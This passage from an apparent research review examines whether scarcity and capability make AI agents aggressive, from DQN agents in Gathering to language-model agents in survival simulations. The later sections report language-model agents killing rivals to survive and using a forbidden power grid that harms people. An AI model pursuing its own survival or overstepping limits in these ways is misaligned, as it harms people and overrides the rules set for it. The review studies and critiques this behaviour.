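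Researchers could also pair unequal networks, as Perolat and colleagues did in the commons game, and count how often each player tags the other. Agents with small and large networks could each face an opponent of either size, which gives four cases to compare. In the apple-flow model, an agent never gains by attacking an equal that fights back. But when apples are scarce, a large-network agent that wins 70% of its fights against a small-network agent would gain by attacking, because its rival's 30% is below the model's limit of 38%. If the large-network agent has learned what attacks are worth, it should therefore fire more at the weaker opponent than at an equal. Firing at the same rate at both would suggest a fixed habit that its network made easier to learn.

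## How much do the results depend on the training set-up?

Leibo and colleagues varied three agent settings (network size, discount and replay buffer), and each changed how much agents fired. Later studies of other games found that the choice of exploration method and optimiser can determine whether agents cooperate. Those studies did not count shots in Gathering, so they are a reason to check the scarcity result but do not contradict it.

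### The discount and the replay buffer

Agents with a higher discount factor fired more in Gathering and caught prey alone more often in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute the first result to the delayed benefit of a tag. They give no reason for the second, although the same argument predicts that more patient wolves should cooperate more. A wolf that reaches the prey first can touch it at once for the smaller reward, or wait for its partner and earn the larger one. Suppose the larger reward is double the smaller and the partner is ten steps away. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.70 times as much as a lone capture, so the wolf should hunt alone. At 0.99, it is worth 1.81 times as much, so the wolf should wait.

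A high discount also makes an agent's predictions harder to learn, because each prediction adds up rewards over about 100 steps instead of about 10. Agents might then settle for whichever behaviour is easier. This would explain the extra lone hunting in Wolfpack, but in Gathering the easier behaviour is peaceful picking, and patient agents did less of it. Neither explanation covers both games, so the discount may have worked differently in each.

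Agents defected less in both Gathering and Wolfpack when the researchers increased the replay buffer from 100,000 steps to 1,000,000. They suggest that a larger buffer gives an agent more experience of the other agent's behaviour. In Wolfpack, this helps wolves learn to hunt together. In Gathering, it helps an agent both avoid the beam and aim it, but they think it helps more with avoiding.

In the apple-flow model, better evasion could reduce firing. If dodging doubles the length of an attack from 6 steps to 12, firing becomes worthwhile at an N_apple of 14.8 instead of 12.4, and the net gain from a tag at N_apple = 20 falls from 4.75 apples to 3.25. Attacking is still worthwhile on a scarce map, but the gain is smaller, and an unskilled agent is less likely to discover it.

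However, a larger buffer also holds older experience. Once the buffers are full, the average stored step is 50 episodes old in the small one and 500 episodes old in the large one. Firing rates mostly rose during training, so an agent with the large buffer would train partly against an older, less aggressive version of its rival and have less reason to fight back. This could explain the Gathering result even if agents did not get better at dodging. It does not explain the Wolfpack result well, because old experience there would contain clumsier partners and should make joint hunting seem less rewarding.

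Researchers could separate the two explanations by running ten copies of the game at once with the same two agents. The copies would fill a million-step buffer with experience no older than that in the small buffer. If agents still fired less, the amount of experience would be the cause.

It is not clear whether the discount or the buffer has as large an effect as network size. Leibo and colleagues call the network result "possibly the most interesting", apparently because it reverses between the two games, whereas the discount and the buffer each have the same direction of effect in both. They report the direction of all three effects but not their sizes, which would be hard to compare anyway because a tenfold change in buffer size has no natural equivalent in hidden units. One way to compare them would be to match each to a change in scarcity. If a larger buffer reduced firing by as much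 as shortening the apple timer from 40 steps to 20, and a smaller network reduced it by as much as shortening the timer from 40 to 30, the buffer would matter more.

### A different learning algorithm

All the agents in the 2017 study were DQNs. Many newer studies use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead, and two differences between the methods could matter in Gathering. PPO trains on the agents' most recent experience and then discards it, so it has no replay buffer to enlarge. It also learns a probability for each action, whereas a DQN picks the action with the highest predicted value.

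The second difference affects idle firing. A DQN agent with nothing else to do may fire on every spare step or on none. PPO usually includes a small bonus for varied actions, which spreads an idle agent's choices more evenly. PPO agents should therefore fire idle shots at a steadier rate, which would make deliberate attacks easier to identify.

*SocialJax* has the most extensive PPO results for related games, including three maps of the commons game. Each agent learned either from its own reward or from a reward that all seven shared.

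| Commons map | Return, own reward | Return, shared reward | Apples left, own reward | Apples left, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Rooms with one entrance | 71 | 338 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Rooms with two entrances | 69 | 342 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

Agents that learned from their own rewards left the maps almost bare of apples, even in rooms with a single entrance that one agent could guard with its beam. But the DQN agents of Perolat and colleagues eventually protected their apples by tagging each other.

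The algorithm is only one possible reason for the difference. In *SocialJax*, an eaten apple has at most a 0.025 chance of regrowing per step, compared with 0.1 in the original commons game, and there are seven agents instead of 12. The suite has no selfish DQN agents to compare with PPO. Its closest method to DQN, value decomposition networks, sums the agents' predicted values and trains them as a team, so it changes the reward as well as the algorithm.

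The researchers also did not measure zapping in the commons maps. They measured cooperation by the number of apples left, which would be equally low if agents never fired or if they fired constantly without protecting anything. These results therefore show that selfish PPO agents overharvest, but not whether they are aggressive.

The researchers compared agents that shared one network with agents that each had their own. The training curves showed "essentially identical convergence behavior", and the main results use shared networks, which trained slightly faster. But the curves track returns, and two groups can earn the same returns while firing at different rates.

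The choice between shared and separate networks might matter more in Gathering. Two players that share a network always have the same skill, and the network learns from both players' experience of every fight. In the apple-flow model, attacking an equally skilled rival that fights back never benefits the attacker. With separate networks, one player can become the better shot and gain from attacking. A Gathering experiment with a shared network might therefore produce less firing than the 2017 study, which gave each agent its own network.

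### How much agents explore

Leibo and colleagues describe a single exploration schedule, in which the share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to 10%. Weng and Lee varied exploration in a simpler game and found that more exploration destroyed cooperation (*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

The researchers placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. A single DQN with 96 hidden units chose the moves for all 900, and it based each choice only on the agent's own last move and those of its neighbours. The reward was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Greed and fear were always equal, and the researchers varied both from 0.10 to 0.40. Exploration depended on a temperature setting. At a high temperature, agents chose almost at random, and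 at a low one they nearly always took the action with the higher predicted value. The temperature fell during 95,000 steps of training, and the researchers then turned learning off and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps. They ran every setting with 30 random seeds.

Cooperation fell steadily as agents explored more, and it fell at lower levels of exploration when greed and fear were stronger. Training remained stable, but the network's predicted values for cooperating and defecting moved closer together until they were nearly equal.

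Giving the network two extra facts, the current temperature and how far training had progressed, kept cooperation steady. This suggests that the problem arose partly because the same five facts meant different things at different stages of training. A neighbour's defection could be a random move early on and a settled habit later. Gathering agents have the same difficulty, since they cannot see whether a rival's shot was deliberate.

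The researchers also divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. Cooperation in these groups partly recovered at high exploration, but it started much lower. To compare the two arrangements, the researchers had to define collapse as cooperation falling below 55% for the single network and below 15% for the groups. The comparison is therefore about the shape of the trend and doesn't show that separate networks cooperate more.

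The study's check that the damage happened during training is weaker evidence than its main tests. For this check, the researchers tested agents at a temperature of 1, which they describe as switching exploration off. But by their own formula, agents act more randomly at a temperature of 1 than at the 0.10 used in the main tests. An agent choosing between two actions would pick one with a predicted advantage of 0.25 only 56% of the time at a temperature of 1, compared with 92% at 0.10.

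Larger networks and larger buffers both increased cooperation when exploration was low, but neither prevented the collapse. The buffer result matches the 2017 study. The network result matches the one for Wolfpack but is the opposite of the one for Gathering. The idea that larger networks learn the harder behaviour cannot explain the network result, because cooperating and defecting are each a single choice in this game and take equal skill. Weng and Lee also warn that stored experience reflects other agents' outdated policies, and the same concern applies to the large buffer in Gathering.

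Exploration would probably work differently in Gathering than in the grid game, where half of random moves are defections, each of which immediately harms four neighbours. In Gathering, only one random action in eight is a shot, and it takes two hits to tag a player, so random play rarely removes anyone.

Random exploration interrupts planned attacks. When 10% of actions are random, an agent takes an unintended action on 8.75% of steps and completes a six-step attack as planned 58% of the time. When half of its actions are random, that falls to 3%. Reducing exploration more slowly would leave agents less time to practise complete attacks, which should delay aggression, but it would also give them more chances to land two hits by luck and learn the value of tagging. An experiment would be needed to determine which effect is stronger.

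### The optimiser and the size of the reward

The optimiser, the procedure that turns a network's errors into changes in its weights, can determine whether agents keep cooperating. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) started with agents that already cooperated and tested whether further training undid that cooperation.

They also multiplied every reward by a constant between 0.25 and 4. This does not change how the choices in the game rank. For example, if peace earns a reward of 2 and attacking earns 3, multiplying by 4 gives 8 and 12. But it does change the errors a network learns from, which grow with the rewards.

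The agents had two connected parts, an *actor* that chose actions and a *critic* that predicted future reward. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- **Open:** the actor and critic shared their early layers, and the critic's errors changed those layers.
- **Blocked:** the critic learned as before, but its errors could not change the layers that the actor used.
- **No critic:** the actor learned directly from the rewards of complete episodes.

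The two games were MinEx, in which two agents did best when each produced one of two goods and traded, and CleanUp-lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup. The researchers counted a run as collapsed when its agents failed a fixed test of cooperation at five checks in a row. The table shows how many runs collapsed.

| Rewards multiplied by | MinEx, open | MinEx, blocked | CleanUp-lite, open |
|---|---|---|---|
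| 0.25 | 2 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| 1 | 30 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 | 56 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| 4 | 60 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 11 of 20 |

Agents without a critic never collapsed in either game, and neither did the blocked agents in CleanUp-lite. A direct measurement of the learning signal fits this pattern. The critic's push on the shared layers was about 1.4 times as strong as the actor's when rewards were a quarter of their normal size, and about 56 times as strong when rewards were four times their normal size.

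These results came from one optimiser per game. In MinEx the researchers used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and capped the size of each update. In CleanUp-lite they used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with no cap. When they swapped the two, none of the 225 MinEx runs with SGD collapsed, while all 300 CleanUp-lite runs with Adam did, including those without a critic. So the open arrangement is neither necessary nor sufficient for collapse, and the optimiser and cap together can determine whether a run collapses.

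The experiment doesn't transfer directly to Gathering. A DQN has no separate actor and chooses actions directly from its value predictions, so there is nothing to block. Hao and colleagues also studied whether agents keep a behaviour they already have, whereas the 2017 agents had to discover aggression from scratch. Agents in CleanUp-lite can zap each other, but the study measures cooperation by returns, apples and pollution, so it provides little evidence about aggression.

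The result about reward size still matters for scarcity. In the apple-flow model, once N_apple passes 20, doubling the timer halves all four payoffs. The players' relative incentives stay the same, but the networks learn from smaller payoffs. A change in how often agents fire beyond that point could therefore come partly from how DQNs handle small values.

A simple control would be to train some pairs at N_apple = 40 with apples worth one point, and others on the same map with apples worth two. The two games are strategically identical, so any difference in firing would come from the learning process.

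### Agents that reciprocate

The 2017 agents were rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), Eccles, Hughes and colleagues mixed such agents, which they call innovators, with imitators that also earned a reward for treating others as the innovator did.

The imitators needed a measure of how considerate an agent was. In one version, the researchers wrote the measure themselves. For the commons game, they counted the other apples, up to three, near each apple an agent took, because taking an isolated apple does the most damage. In the other version, a network learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's future reward.

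Groups of five selfish agents soon stripped the commons map of apples. They collected their apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway for steady picking. Groups with one innovator and four imitators also began to overharvest, but their returns and sustainability then recovered, because when the innovator picked greedily, the four imitators now did the same.

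In a typical episode, the mixed group came quite close to running out of apples. The researchers suggest that scarcity may have helped, since each agent's actions affect the others more when apples are scarce, "leading to a better learning signal for reciprocity". This is a conjecture, because they did not vary scarcity. The group could just as well have come so close to running out because the imitators' restraint was imperfect.

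The idea that scarcity helps agents learn to reciprocate is more plausible in the commons game than in Gathering. In the commons game, taking one of the last apples in a patch slows or ends its regrowth, so a single action has a large effect. In the Gathering model, when one player takes an apple, its rival loses nothing if N_apple is below 10. Above 10, the rival loses one apple, and that loss does not grow as scarcity increases. Scarcity also gives agents fewer events to learn from, since the ten cells supply at most 500 apples per episode at N_apple = 20 and 100 at N_apple = 100. If scarcity helps agents learn to reciprocate in Gathering, the benefit should be greatest at moderate scarcity.

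The study also doesn't show whether agents would learn to return fire. In its version of the commons game, agents could fine each other but not remove each other, and the imitators copied how others harvested. To test this, researchers could reward an imitator in Gathering for matching its rival's recent rate of tags, and vary how quickly apples respawn. The imitator would need memory, which the 2017 agents lacked, to track the rival's past tags.

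### A different partner

Leibo and colleagues trained agents in pairs, so an agent's firing may be a response to one particular rival. In their reciprocity study, Eccles and colleagues found a clear case of behaviour that depended on training partners. They took an innovator that had learned to clean the river in Cleanup alongside four imitators, then continued training with several copies of it together. The copies quickly became more selfish and the group's reward fell, because the innovator's cooperation had depended on partners that would copy its selfishness.

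Lanctot and colleagues measured more directly how much agents depend on their training partners, using a method called *joint policy correlation*. They trained several pairs separately with the same settings, then paired the first player from each run with the second player from every other run. If agents have learned something general, they should score about as well with partners from other runs as with their training partners.

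| Game | Average return, training partner | Average return, other partners | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering without tagging | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |
| Laser Tag, map small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser Tag, map small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser Tag, map small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |

The Gathering figure comes from a version without tagging, so it shows only that apple picking works with any partner. The researchers attribute this to the game requiring no coordination. Laser Tag, in which players shoot at each other, is a closer guide to what might happen with tagging enabled. Agents in that game lost between a third and nearly three quarters of their return with unfamiliar partners.

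An agent's return might be lower with a stranger because, for example, it stops firing, or because it keeps firing but misses when the stranger dodges differently. The losses in Laser Tag are averages of the score, so they can't show which occurred.

The same method would answer the question for Gathering if researchers recorded shots and tags as well as apples. Ten pairs would give ten original pairings and 90 new ones. If agents fired as often at strangers but tagged them less, they would have learned a general habit of firing, but their aim would be specific to the rival they trained with. If they also fired less, the 2017 firing rates would partly depend on which agents were paired. The pairs would need to have trained at the same level of scarcity, because otherwise researchers couldn't separate the effect of a new partner from the effect of a new map.

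Training against a mixture of opponents can reduce the dependence. Lanctot and colleagues used a method of this kind called *deep cognitive hierarchies*, which reduced the loss on the three Laser Tag maps to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%. If agents trained this way also showed the scarcity effect in Gathering, the effect would be less likely to depend on the shared history of two agents.

### What a firm claim would need

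Since so many training choices can alter what agents learn, a claim about scarcity or network size needs enough separate training runs and enough different set-ups. The sample size should be the number of runs, because two agents that trained together are not independent and a thousand test episodes with the same pair still sample only one outcome of training.

The study of optimisers and reward size shows how much the number of runs matters. In CleanUp-lite with the largest rewards, 11 of 20 open runs collapsed and none of the 20 blocked runs did. The 95% intervals for the true rates, roughly 34% to 74% and 0% to 16%, do not overlap. In a smaller test from the same checkpoint, 3 of 5 open runs collapsed and none of the 5 blocked runs did. Those intervals, about 23% to 88% and 0% to 43%, overlap a good deal. To check that the result did not depend on that exact checkpoint, Hao and colleagues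 repeated the comparison from four slightly altered versions of it. Across all five starting points, 19 of 25 open runs collapsed and none of the 25 blocked runs did, which is much more convincing than the smaller test alone.

They also took precautions that would suit a study of Gathering. They fixed their measures before the main runs and corrected for testing several hypotheses at once. In CleanUp-lite, they gave the compared runs the same random seeds so that they could measure the effect of reward size within each seed. A Gathering study could do the same with the apple timer by training a pair of agents from the same initial weights at every level of scarcity and calculating how the pair's firing changed. It should plot every run as well as the average.

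Intervals alone would not show whether a result depends on one set of defaults. Weng and Lee found that larger networks cooperated more when exploration was low, but that this advantage disappeared when it was high. Running 30 seeds at a single level of exploration would have given a precise result that did not hold at other levels. The 2017 researchers plotted the discount, the buffer and the network size separately, so their plots don't show whether, for instance, a larger network still makes agents fire more when the buffer is ten times as large.

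A sweep of such combinations is feasible. Testing six apple timers with two values each of network size, discount, buffer size, exploration schedule and optimiser would require 192 combinations, or 3,840 runs with 20 seeds each. At 40 million steps per run, as in the 2017 study, that is about 154 billion steps. *SocialJax* takes up to three hours to train agents for a billion steps on one graphics processor in its simpler games, so the sweep would take about 19 days at that speed. DQN agents with large replay buffers would be slower, but several processors could share the work.

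For each of the 32 agent set-ups, the researchers could then report how much firing changed with scarcity, with an uncertainty interval. They could do the same for network size, for each of the 16 combinations of the other settings at each timer. If firing rose with scarcity in nearly all the set-ups, the claim would not depend on the 2017 defaults. If it rose in only half, they would have to name the training method whenever they stated the result.

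## Do language-model agents attack when resources run short?

In a test with two agents and no food, three of eight language models attacked in at least half of the trials, and the other five never did. The test had no condition with plenty of food, so it cannot show that the shortage caused the attacks. Other researchers have varied the resources, but they mostly measured harms other than attacks.

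A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually also to follow instructions. Researchers describe a game to it in words and ask for its next move. Unlike the DQN agents in Gathering, a language model starts the game already trained on text about hunger, theft, war and video games, and in these studies the game's rewards do not change its network. It may therefore attack on its first move, or never attack, however much reward an attack would bring.

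Unlike a DQN, a language model is also affected by the wording of its prompt. It usually learns from the prompt that it can attack and what it would gain, whereas an agent in Gathering has to find out by accident what its beam does.

### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a 30-by-30 grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. An agent spends 1 unit of energy on each step if it stays still and 2 if it moves. Food gives it 50 units, and it dies when its energy runs out. It sees only nearby squares, keeps notes from its last three steps, and writes out its thoughts before each move.

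An agent can also send messages, give energy away, spend 150 units to create offspring, or attack. An attack kills another agent and transfers its energy to the attacker. The prompt sets no goal, but it says agents can "attack and kill" others to get their energy. The researchers report similar behaviour when the prompt uses "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", though all three wordings present attacking as an option.

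In the trial that matters most here, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each, and the grid held no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. (The paper's text describes the change for Gemini 2.5 Flash the wrong way round.)

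The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations of the gift counts fit six trials exactly. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged 0.333 gifts per trial with a standard deviation of 0.816, which matches one trial with two gifts and five with none. The table converts the percentages on the assumption of six trials.

| Model | Trials with attacks, default prompt | Trials with attacks, "game" prompt | Trials with gifts, default prompt | Trials with gifts, "game" prompt |
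|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With only six trials, the estimated attack rates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's attack rate under the default prompt runs from about 44% to 97%, and a model that attacked in none of its six trials could have a true rate of up to 39%. If the extra sentence had no effect, a change as large as GPT-4o's would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the differences between GPT-4o and the models that never attacked than for the effect of the word "game".

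Masumori and Ikegami attribute the attacks to survival habits that models pick up from human writing. Some of the agents' messages fit that idea, such as "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But a second experiment makes a general drive to survive less plausible. The researchers told single agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a lethal strip of poison. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of trials, which fits its readiness to kill for energy. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time, although it had killed for energy in half of the trials in the first experiment. Gemini may simply have followed whatever the prompt made most prominent.

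### Are larger models more aggressive?

The paper's own table contradicts a simple reading of its claim that aggression appeared "exclusively in larger models". In the poison experiment, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although the paper names both as larger models, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as Pro under the default prompt.

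The small models from OpenAI and Anthropic (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku) never attacked, which is consistent with a weaker claim about size. But a model's developer predicts whether it attacks at least as well as its size does. Both of Google's models attacked, one of OpenAI's four did, and neither of Anthropic's did. The models also differ in their training text and in how their developers taught them to behave. The Gathering researchers could change the number of hidden units and leave the rest of the agent alone, so even their comparison of two sizes isolates the effect of size better than this one does.

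### What would count as an effect of scarcity

The two-agent trial was run only without food, so GPT-4o might have attacked just as often with food in view. There is some reason to suspect this, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked at times in the same paper's larger simulation, which had food on the map. That simulation ran for 1,000 steps with a limit of 60 agents, so its attack rates can't serve as a control for the two-agent trial.

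Scarcity wouldn't necessarily increase attacks under these rules, because when food is plentiful, agents need an attack less but gain more from it. In Gathering, tagging a rival would bring no benefit if no apples grew. In the energy trial, the attacker takes the victim's stored energy. Killing a rival with 20 units lets an agent sit still for about 20 more steps, or make ten more moves in search of food, not knowing there is none. In the larger simulation, one agent held 343 units, so killing it would have yielded about 17 times as much energy.

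The obvious control is to run the same pair with the same prompt and some food nearby, varying only the amount of food. About 30 trials at each level would usually detect a fall in the attack rate from 83% to 50%. Starting energy should be varied separately, because it changes both the agent's need and the size of the prize.

### Studies that vary the resources

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested three levels of resources, but the victims were people, not rival agents. Four copies of the same model had to survive 13 turns, and each used one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid. The prompt included a warning that the grid powered hospitals and homes and that using it harmed humans. It also set survival as each agent's primary goal, which Masumori and Ikegami's prompt did not.

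Each of the four agents needed 12.5 units to last the game. An agent started with 30, 15 or 10 units, and the shared battery held the same amount as one agent. At the lowest level, all four could still survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. The researchers ran each of 11 models ten times at each level. The table gives the average number of times the group used the forbidden grid for seven of the models.

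| Model | Start with 30 units | Start with 15 units | Start with 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Five of the 11 models used the grid significantly more when resources were low. These were the first four in the table and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, which went only from 0 uses to 0.9. Resources made no clear difference for the other six. The choice of model mattered much more than scarcity. Gemini 2.0 Flash took from the grid about 25 times even when every agent had more than twice the power it needed.

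For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, most of the increase came between 30 and 15 units, although no agent needed extra power at either level. Real danger of death therefore explains little of it. These models may have reacted to a low or falling number, or to the warning the simulation gives an agent when its power drops below 5.

Larger models do not consistently do more harm here either. When resources were low, Qwen 2.5 72B used the grid about 12 times as often as Qwen 2.5 7B. But use also varied between two 70-billion-parameter models that differ in their training. Llama 3.3 70B used the grid 5.4 times, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which is also built on Llama, used it 21 times.

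*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the original question because its agents can rob and fight one another. The researchers simulated a band of eight hunter-gatherers, each run by GPT-5-mini, and assigned each agent one of four moral outlooks: selfish, loyal to kin, kind to those who reciprocate, or kind to everyone. Agents collected plants, hunted animals and raised offspring. The researchers ran the simulation eight times with abundant food and four times with scarce food.

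Killings occurred, though rarely, when food was scarce. Selfish agents attacked each other as competitors, and kin-loyal agents struck first at selfish ones. Agents who were kind to everyone did not see others as threats in this way. Some kin-loyal agents were still alive at step 80 in six of the eight runs with abundant food but in none of the four with scarce food.

The main results are counts of survivors rather than attacks, so they don't show how much more often agents fought when food was short. The assigned outlooks also limit what we can learn from the killings, because a model told to be selfish is partly following instructions when it attacks a competitor. More interestingly, scarcity did not lead to a general fight. Who attacked whom depended on the agents' beliefs about each other, which a DQN with no memory cannot represent.

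### Capability in groups

Agents can also do badly with a limited resource by overcrowding it, which Johnson (2026) studied in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try using a shared resource with room for one to six of them. If too many tried, each agent that tried lost a point and each that held back gained one. The agents ran on small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which forecast the next round's demand from recent numbers.

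Johnson compared these populations with a simple one in which each agent flips a weighted coin. When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, the populations with varied models and learning overloaded it more often than the coin-flippers did, and when it had more room, they overloaded it less often. With one place for seven agents, the most elaborate population, whose agents also formed groups, overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, while seven coin-flippers would overload it about 26% of the time.

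The result is weaker evidence about capability than the title suggests. The coin-flip baseline is hard to beat because its odds already match the capacity, so with one place for seven agents, each tries one time in seven. "Sophistication" in this study also means adding variety, learning and grouping to a population, not using larger networks. Agents could not attack each other, and when the resource was nearly always overloaded, the agents with the highest scores were mostly those that stayed away.

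Johnson cites a follow-up in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game and the larger models did worse. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also reports a "model-size inversion" in a game of this type. More capable models may crowd in together because they make similar forecasts, not because they are aggressive. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) makes a related point from earlier public-goods experiments, in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

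A model's training can affect its agents' behavior more than its size does. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran another version of Sugarscape, in which 100 agents each needed both sugar and spice and had to trade to get enough. Every agent received the same prompt, which described a self-interested exploiter. Agents running the unmodified 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B completed 21.6% of their trades, and 13% avoided starvation. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples of cooperative argument from a different game. With the same prompt and number of parameters, agents completed 91.5% of their trades, and 85% avoided starvation.

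The environment supplied the same resources in both cases, so the unmodified agents largely caused their own shortage, much as the DQN agents did in the commons game. The agents had no way to attack, although they could agree to a trade and then withhold the goods. The experiment shows that training can override a hostile prompt, but it did not test whether training would also stop agents from killing for food.

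### Programs that play Gathering

Gallego instead asked language models to write programs that played Gathering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a program and revised it three times based on its performance. Ten copies of one program played together in every test. Gallego repeated the process three times for each set-up and scored the programs on five random seeds.

Some models received only the previous program and its average reward per agent as feedback. Others also received scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a definition of each. In both cases the instruction was to maximise reward per agent.

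The published examples of code differed considerably with the kind of feedback, but the total harvest hardly changed. A program from the reward-only condition gave each agent a strip of the map but also included rules for attacking, chasing and fleeing. A program from the other condition assigned each agent the apple cells it could reach before anyone else and never fired.

| Feedback | Claude Sonnet 4.6, apples per step | Gemini 3.1 Pro, apples per step |
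|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 1.85 | 3.71 |
| Reward only | 3.47 | 4.58 |
| Reward and social scores | 3.53 | 4.59 |

It is unclear how much the programs attacked, because the main results leave out the peace score and the code excerpts come from selected runs. Gemini's programs harvested 4.58 apples per step, close to the map's limit of 4.8, which suggests that they rarely fought. A program can contain combat rules that it seldom uses, particularly when each copy stays in its own strip and fires only at close range.

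The programs also gained nothing by attacking. All ten players ran the same code, and the language model received only their average reward, which stays the same at best when one copy tags another and takes its apples. In the 2017 study, by contrast, each agent learned from the apples it collected itself and could gain by taking a rival's. Any combat rules the language model wrote probably came from what it had learned about such games in training. The prompt may have encouraged them, since it called the task a social dilemma, described the beam as a way to remove rivals, and listed a ready-made function named "exploitative_action".

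The wording of the extra feedback may also have discouraged attacks. Its definition of peace referred to "aggressive beaming" and explained that a higher score meant less aggression. Because the models received all four social scores together, the experiment can't show whether they stopped firing because the scores helped them plan or because the wording made firing sound bad. Showing the peace score under a neutral name, such as "average players in play", would help separate these explanations.

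Gallego also didn't vary scarcity. A closer match to the 2017 experiment would have two language models write separate programs, show each model only its own player's score, and repeat the contest with several apple respawn times. Counting tags would show whether the programs tag more when apples are scarce, as the trained agents did.

### Small changes of wording

A single sentence about a game seemed to remove most of GPT-4o's attacks, and later work suggests that even less meaningful changes can have large effects. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They varied how the prompt presented the payoffs and the agents' assigned character without changing either, and ran each version 30 times.

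GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the prompt gave their character in a plain format, and 23.0% of the time when it gave a matching character in a descriptive format. The table shows the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, that each type of edit caused.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the character description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
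| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the record of past moves | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

For three of the four models, the change of format affected cooperation more when two copies of the model played each other than when the model played fixed opponents, such as one that always cooperates. GPT-5.2's cooperation moved by 75 points against a copy of itself and by an average of 27 points against fixed opponents. An agent that defects a little more often prompts its partner to defect too, so the difference between formats grows over the rounds. For DeepSeek V3.2, the change of format had a smaller effect when two copies played each other.

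Ye and colleagues did not study food or attacks, so their figures don't apply directly here. In their test, framing, the closest match to Masumori and Ikegami's extra sentence, had a much smaller effect than the 67-point fall for GPT-4o. The gap could come from differences between the models or games, or partly from luck in six trials. Zhou and colleagues found that rewriting their prompts made little difference to how well agents stuck to their assigned outlooks, but they did not measure how often agents fought.

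A single prompt is therefore weak evidence about a model's general tendency to attack. For a claim about scarcity, whether attacks rise as food runs short matters more than the attack rate under any one wording. Researchers could test this by writing ten versions of the same prompt, running each at several levels of food, and checking whether attacks rise in most of them. They should also include newer models, because the most detailed results here come from models released in 2024 and 2025. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still call the collective behaviour of language models under-explored.

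## Do the broad claims drawn from Gathering hold for people and animals?

The claim that scarcity leads to conflict holds in part. Some animals fight harder when food is short, but many fight most when it is neither scarce nor abundant. Herders on poor land in Namibia harmed each other more often than herders on better land, but people in laboratory commons games often avoid using up the shared resource by talking to each other. The claim that more capable agents are more aggressive has much weaker support.

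### What the authors and the press claimed

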